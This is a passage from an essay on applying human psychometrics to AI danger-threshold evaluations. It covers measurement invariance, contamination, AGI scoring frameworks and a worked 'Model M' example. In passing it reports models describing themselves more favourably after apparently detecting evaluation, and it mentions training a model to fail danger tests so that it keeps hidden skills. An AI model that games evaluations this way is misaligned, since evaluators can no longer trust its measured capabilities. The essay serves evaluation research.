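| No shrinkage | 91 | 6% |
| Shrink toward the experts' mean of 100 | 92.4 | 8% |
| Shrink toward Model M's own average of 115 | 94.6 | 16% |
| Treat Model M as an expert and use all five scores | 99 | 45% |
| Treat Model M as one of a group of AI models averaging 85 | 88 | Under 0.1% |

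Nobody drew Model M at random from any of these groups, so no fact about it determines which estimate is right. But the choice of estimate can change the decision. The safeguards against the smaller harm were worth applying above a probability of 10%, so they are worthwhile if the developer shrinks the score toward 115 but not toward 100.

Leaving the score at 91 also involves an assumption, since the 6% figure is correct only if every true score was equally plausible before the test. But outsiders can at least check an unadjusted score. The developer should report it with its error band and state whether a reasonable choice of comparison group would change the decision.

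### Does the test measure the same thing?

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if test-takers with the same true ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

Psychologists usually check this by fitting a simple equation in each group:

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

Configural invariance, the weakest form of measurement invariance, requires the same tests to cluster together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, where a loading is how much a test's score rises with ability. Scalar invariance adds the requirement of equal intercepts, where an intercept is the score's starting level.

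Suppose the software used for the error-recovery test takes 8 points off every AI system's score. The intercept is lower for AI systems than for experts, and Model M's score of 91 reflects an ability of 99. The developer could still compare two AI models fairly, because both lose 8 points, but could not fairly compare a model with an expert. Suppose instead that the loading is half as large for AI systems as for experts, so a system whose ability is 18 points below the expert average scores only 9 points below it. Model M's 91 would then reflect an ability of 82, and the gap between any two AI models' scores would be half the gap between their abilities.

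Invariance can fail even among people. *Measurement Invariance of the WISC-V across a Clinical Sample* (Becker, Maurer and colleagues, 2024) compared 91 German children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with 91 similar children without it. The clusters and loadings matched, but the intercepts differed on five of the ten main subtests. A child with the disorder and a child without it could therefore have the same underlying ability but different expected scores on, for example, repeating digits. Becker and colleagues advise great caution when interpreting the index profiles of children with the disorder.

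*GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of cultural values in language models, notes that researchers dispute whether comparisons between countries need strict invariance, since established human surveys don't achieve it. So a comparison can still be useful when invariance fails, depending on how large the failure is.

The comparison fails badly on personality and attitude questionnaires. These often pair an item with its reverse, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet," and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. The correlations between ordinary and reversed items ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people but from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Response bias, such as a habit of agreeing with everything, explained 9% to 16% of the variance in people's answers and 81% to 90% in the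 models'.

A high reliability coefficient would not reveal this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites an experiment in which three language models took a standard personality questionnaire. Their answers could look consistent by the usual measure without having the five-trait structure found in people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and moral views, argues that language models don't meet the assumptions of factor analysis.

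Those questionnaires have no right answers. A habit of agreeing can't help a model troubleshoot a failed procedure, so these results say little about ability tests. For ability, a more relevant question is whether models and people find the same problems hard, and the evidence on that is mixed:

- *RIDE* (2025) compared human ratings of how hard math problems are with models' accuracy on them. The correlation was −0.52. A negative figure is what one would expect, since accuracy should fall as difficulty rises, but the relationship is only moderate.
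- *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a much closer match for GPT-3.5, with a correlation of 0.83 between difficulty for the model and for people. It adds that the match varies widely between subjects and tests.
- *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to predict how hard students would find exam questions. The correlation with actual difficulty was 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.34 for the newer GPT-5. The models agreed more with each other than with the students' results.

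The last study concerns models' judgments of difficulty rather than their performance, but it suggests that agreement among models is poor evidence that they resemble people.

On many Wechsler subtests, the psychologist starts with easier items and stops after several failures in a row, assuming the person would fail the harder ones too. If a correlation of about 0.5 is typical, a model may fail several items that people find easy when it could have passed later ones that people find hard. Irregular's method, which finds the difficulty at which a model's success rate drops to a chosen level, is open to the same error if its difficulty ratings come only from people.

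### Predicting an untested ability

Psychologists never test everything, so they assume that a person who does well on the tests they gave would do fairly well on similar ones they left out. A developer who skipped Model M's error-recovery test and relied on its knowledge score and the correlations among the experts' scores would have predicted an error-recovery score of about 118, with a 95% range of 94 to 142, but Model M scored 91.

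The strong correlations between benchmarks across AI models come partly from comparing old models with new ones, so they support such predictions less than they seem to. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* split models by release date, the largest component's share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four later ones. This drop is weak evidence of growing specialization, because four models on four benchmarks would produce a figure of roughly 60% even if the scores were unrelated. The result therefore doesn't show how strongly abilities are correlated among leading models.

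A developer can also weaken the connection through training. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If training on legal questions raises a model's accuracy in law by 10 percentage points, the model gets about 176 more answers right, while the same improvement in chemistry would add only about 30. The model's overall score rises even though the legal training gives no reason to expect better chemistry.

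A norm group includes people with many kinds of education, so the correlations between their abilities already account for specialization. Among AI models, these correlations depend on what developers choose to train, and they can change with the next release. A developer should therefore test every ability that a danger threshold depends on rather than infer one from the others.

### One test-taker or several

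A psychologist doesn't let a person use a calculator on an arithmetic subtest, because the score is supposed to describe the person. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They concede that this is like concluding that a calculator makes someone more intelligent.

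In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) treats the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 as a reason to give the model less credit. That objection matters when measuring intelligence but not when measuring danger, so the higher score is the relevant one for a safety assessor.

A model's answers can also change during a test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cites research in which models described themselves more favorably as a personality questionnaire went on, with scores shifting by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The models had apparently detected signs of evaluation. People also present themselves favorably, but psychologists have norms for how much people usually do so.

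People can also combine the strengths of separate systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026) examined statements by NVIDIA's chief executive and OpenAI's president that Astra was, or might be, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It noted that a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, and that Astra then formalized and verified the proof. AGI Society argues that abilities shown across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. That is correct for a claim about one system, but someone planning harm can use both systems.

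Suppose an attacker can pair Model M with any of ten other models, whose error-recovery scores vary as much as the experts' do. The best of the ten would score about 123 on average. If the two models worked together perfectly, the pair's lowest score would be Model M's 112 for planning. In practice, the ten models might share a weakness, and passing work between systems would introduce some errors. But the release of a new partner model could make Model M more dangerous even if Model M stayed the same.

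The differences between models and people also let researchers do two things that psychologists cannot do with people. Sühr and colleagues note that an evaluator can change the order of the answer options and see how this affects exactly the same model. An evaluator can also give two models identical extra training on a type of task before comparing them, so that neither benefits from having practiced more.

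### Questions the model has seen before

Publishers of clinical tests restrict who can buy them, and psychologists usually wait before retesting someone, because familiarity with a test raises scores. Many AI benchmarks are public, and developers train models on much of the public web, so test questions or close copies of them can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination.

Companies sometimes deliberately "juice" their results by training on material very similar or identical to the test, according to *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). Developers also choose training methods that raise scores on well-known benchmarks, which creates a feedback loop that human testing lacks.

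Suppose Model M's knowledge test has 100 questions, and the experts average 60 correct answers with a standard deviation of 10. Model M's score of 130 means that it got 80 right. If 25 questions had leaked and it answered all of those correctly, it got only 55 of the other 75 (73%), which corresponds to a score of 120. The gap between its knowledge and error-recovery scores would shrink from 39 points to 29, assuming the error-recovery score was sound. Memorized answers probably help less with error recovery, because the model has to respond to mistakes it has just made. Contamination could therefore make a profile look more uneven than it is.

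Even without leaks, a model's score may not carry over to new questions. Sühr and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks. Models kept roughly the same ranking on the new images, but their accuracy changed considerably. The new images may have been harder, so this doesn't prove contamination. But a danger threshold is defined by a level of capability, so a test that only ranks models reliably isn't enough.

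Contamination usually makes a model look too capable, which leads to false alarms. A developer could cause the opposite error by training a model to fail the questions in a known danger test, which would lower its score without removing the skill. Fresh questions protect against both errors. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or replacing them with similar ones, and Burnell and colleagues recommend private test sets and an independent audit.

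However, training toward a benchmark can also improve the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. A model that practices thousands of troubleshooting tasks may become better at troubleshooting, and evaluators can check this by testing it on new tasks of the same kind.

### Human categories of ability applied to AI

*A Definition of AGI* is also the most ambitious attempt to apply a theory of human intelligence to AI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its categories of ability come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of factor analysis. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests, including the WISC-V, now follow it to some extent.

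In an October 2025 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted these categories into ten domains, each worth 10% of a total "AGI score," and scored two OpenAI models. Each domain has several types of task, many of them easy for people, and evaluators judge whether a model can do them.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
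| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are outdated. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models, although developers had released much stronger ones.

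The human categories did reveal a weakness that tests of knowledge and mathematics would have missed. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories, so it had to start afresh in each conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "capability contortions," in which a model uses a strength to cover a weakness, such as keeping huge amounts of text in working memory because it can't store them permanently. They consider such workarounds brittle and expect them to fail on tasks that take days or weeks. A workaround might still be good enough for a harmful task that takes an afternoon.

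The AGI score lacks much of what makes a clinical profile interpretable. The scores are shares of tasks completed, and there is no norm group to show how uneven a well-educated adult's scores would be on the same tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents mastery of every domain rather than what a typical graduate can do. If adults had a 90% chance of full marks in each of the ten domains, and the domains were independent, only about 35% would reach 100%.

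*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that standardizing human tests makes the procedure repeatable but does not show that the adapted items measure the same property in machines. The equal weights are also the researchers' choice and don't follow from the theory.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to taking a simple average of the domain scores, because high scores in some domains can hide a total failure in another. He recalculates the score with a range of averages that increasingly penalize low values. GPT-5 drops from 58% (its total in an earlier version of the scores) to 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%.

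The objection to averaging is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend reporting the whole profile. But Fourati's score for GPT-5 depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Some of his averages don't work with a score of zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had replaced them with 1%, GPT-5 would have scored about 36%.

Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but that agreement was probably a coincidence. By his formula, a model with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would get only 38%, yet GPT-5.2 Pro soon reached 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

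Burnell and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, propose to supply the missing norms. Their framework has its own ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. A representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education would do the same tasks as the AI system, under the same conditions. The profile would then show what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. This would be an improvement, but percentiles have a ceiling, like the clipped scores in the jaggedness index, because a system that beats everyone in the sample can't score higher.

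Neither framework was designed to identify dangerous systems. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI capable of creating a pandemic pathogen or attacking critical infrastructure could arrive before AGI. A model with no long-term memory and a total score of 57% might already exceed a danger threshold.

### The case for tests built for AI

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a human psychological test to an AI model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which might produce a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that a test score gets its meaning from a theory of the trait and from evidence in a particular population, and that neither automatically applies to a language model. They would rather researchers find the traits on which models actually differ, write tests for them, and check whether the scores predict how models behave in new situations.

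Categories drawn from human tests may also miss abilities that people don't have. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an "inherently anthropocentric concept" and warn that cognitive frameworks could lead evaluators to overlook important non-human skills. For example, human test batteries have no subtest for coordinating a thousand copies of oneself, because no person can do that.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) objects instead to the field's focus on beating people at separate tasks. A contest between a model and an expert can't show what the two could do together, which is what matters for many kinds of misuse.

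Tests built for AI, like human tests, usually need a population for calibration, but AI models don't have a well-defined one. Sühr and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that the field may need methods that work without a fixed population, but they leave developing them to future research. Writing a test specifically for models also doesn't guarantee that it predicts their behavior. The LLM-native questionnaire gave very consistent results, but the paper's title reports a gap between models' self-reports and their behavior.

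### Why danger still needs a human yardstick

A scale based only on AI models can show that one model is more capable than another, but not whether either is dangerous. Danger thresholds refer to people, such as the specialists in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and the novices in OpenAI's High threshold for biology. Morris and colleagues defend their human baseline with a similar argument, that many safety concerns come from differences between what people and models can do.

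This is a strong reply, but it justifies only some uses of human data. A developer needs to know how well specialists and novices do the dangerous task, so that it can compare the model with them. It doesn't follow that the model's scores should correlate as people's do, or that a gap between scores that is rare in people is meaningful in a model.

The less a test resembles the dangerous task, the more its interpretation depends on measurement invariance. Suppose the developer gives Model M and a group of experts the same realistic failed procedures, and the model diagnoses more of them. The model is then better at that part of the task, even if it works in a completely different way. A high score on a multiple-choice knowledge test suggests practical competence in people because the two usually go together, but that inference may fail for a model. Developers should therefore prefer tests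 that reproduce parts of the dangerous task, and rely less on tests whose value depends on correlations between human abilities.

Model M's 91 is lower than about 73% of experts' scores on the error-recovery test. If the model and the experts worked under comparable conditions, a regulator can use this as a fair description of how they performed. But the regulator can't assume that Model M would also handle unfamiliar mistakes like a slightly below-average expert. Only 4 in 1,000 experts have such a large gap between knowledge and error recovery, but that doesn't show how unusual Model M is among AI systems.
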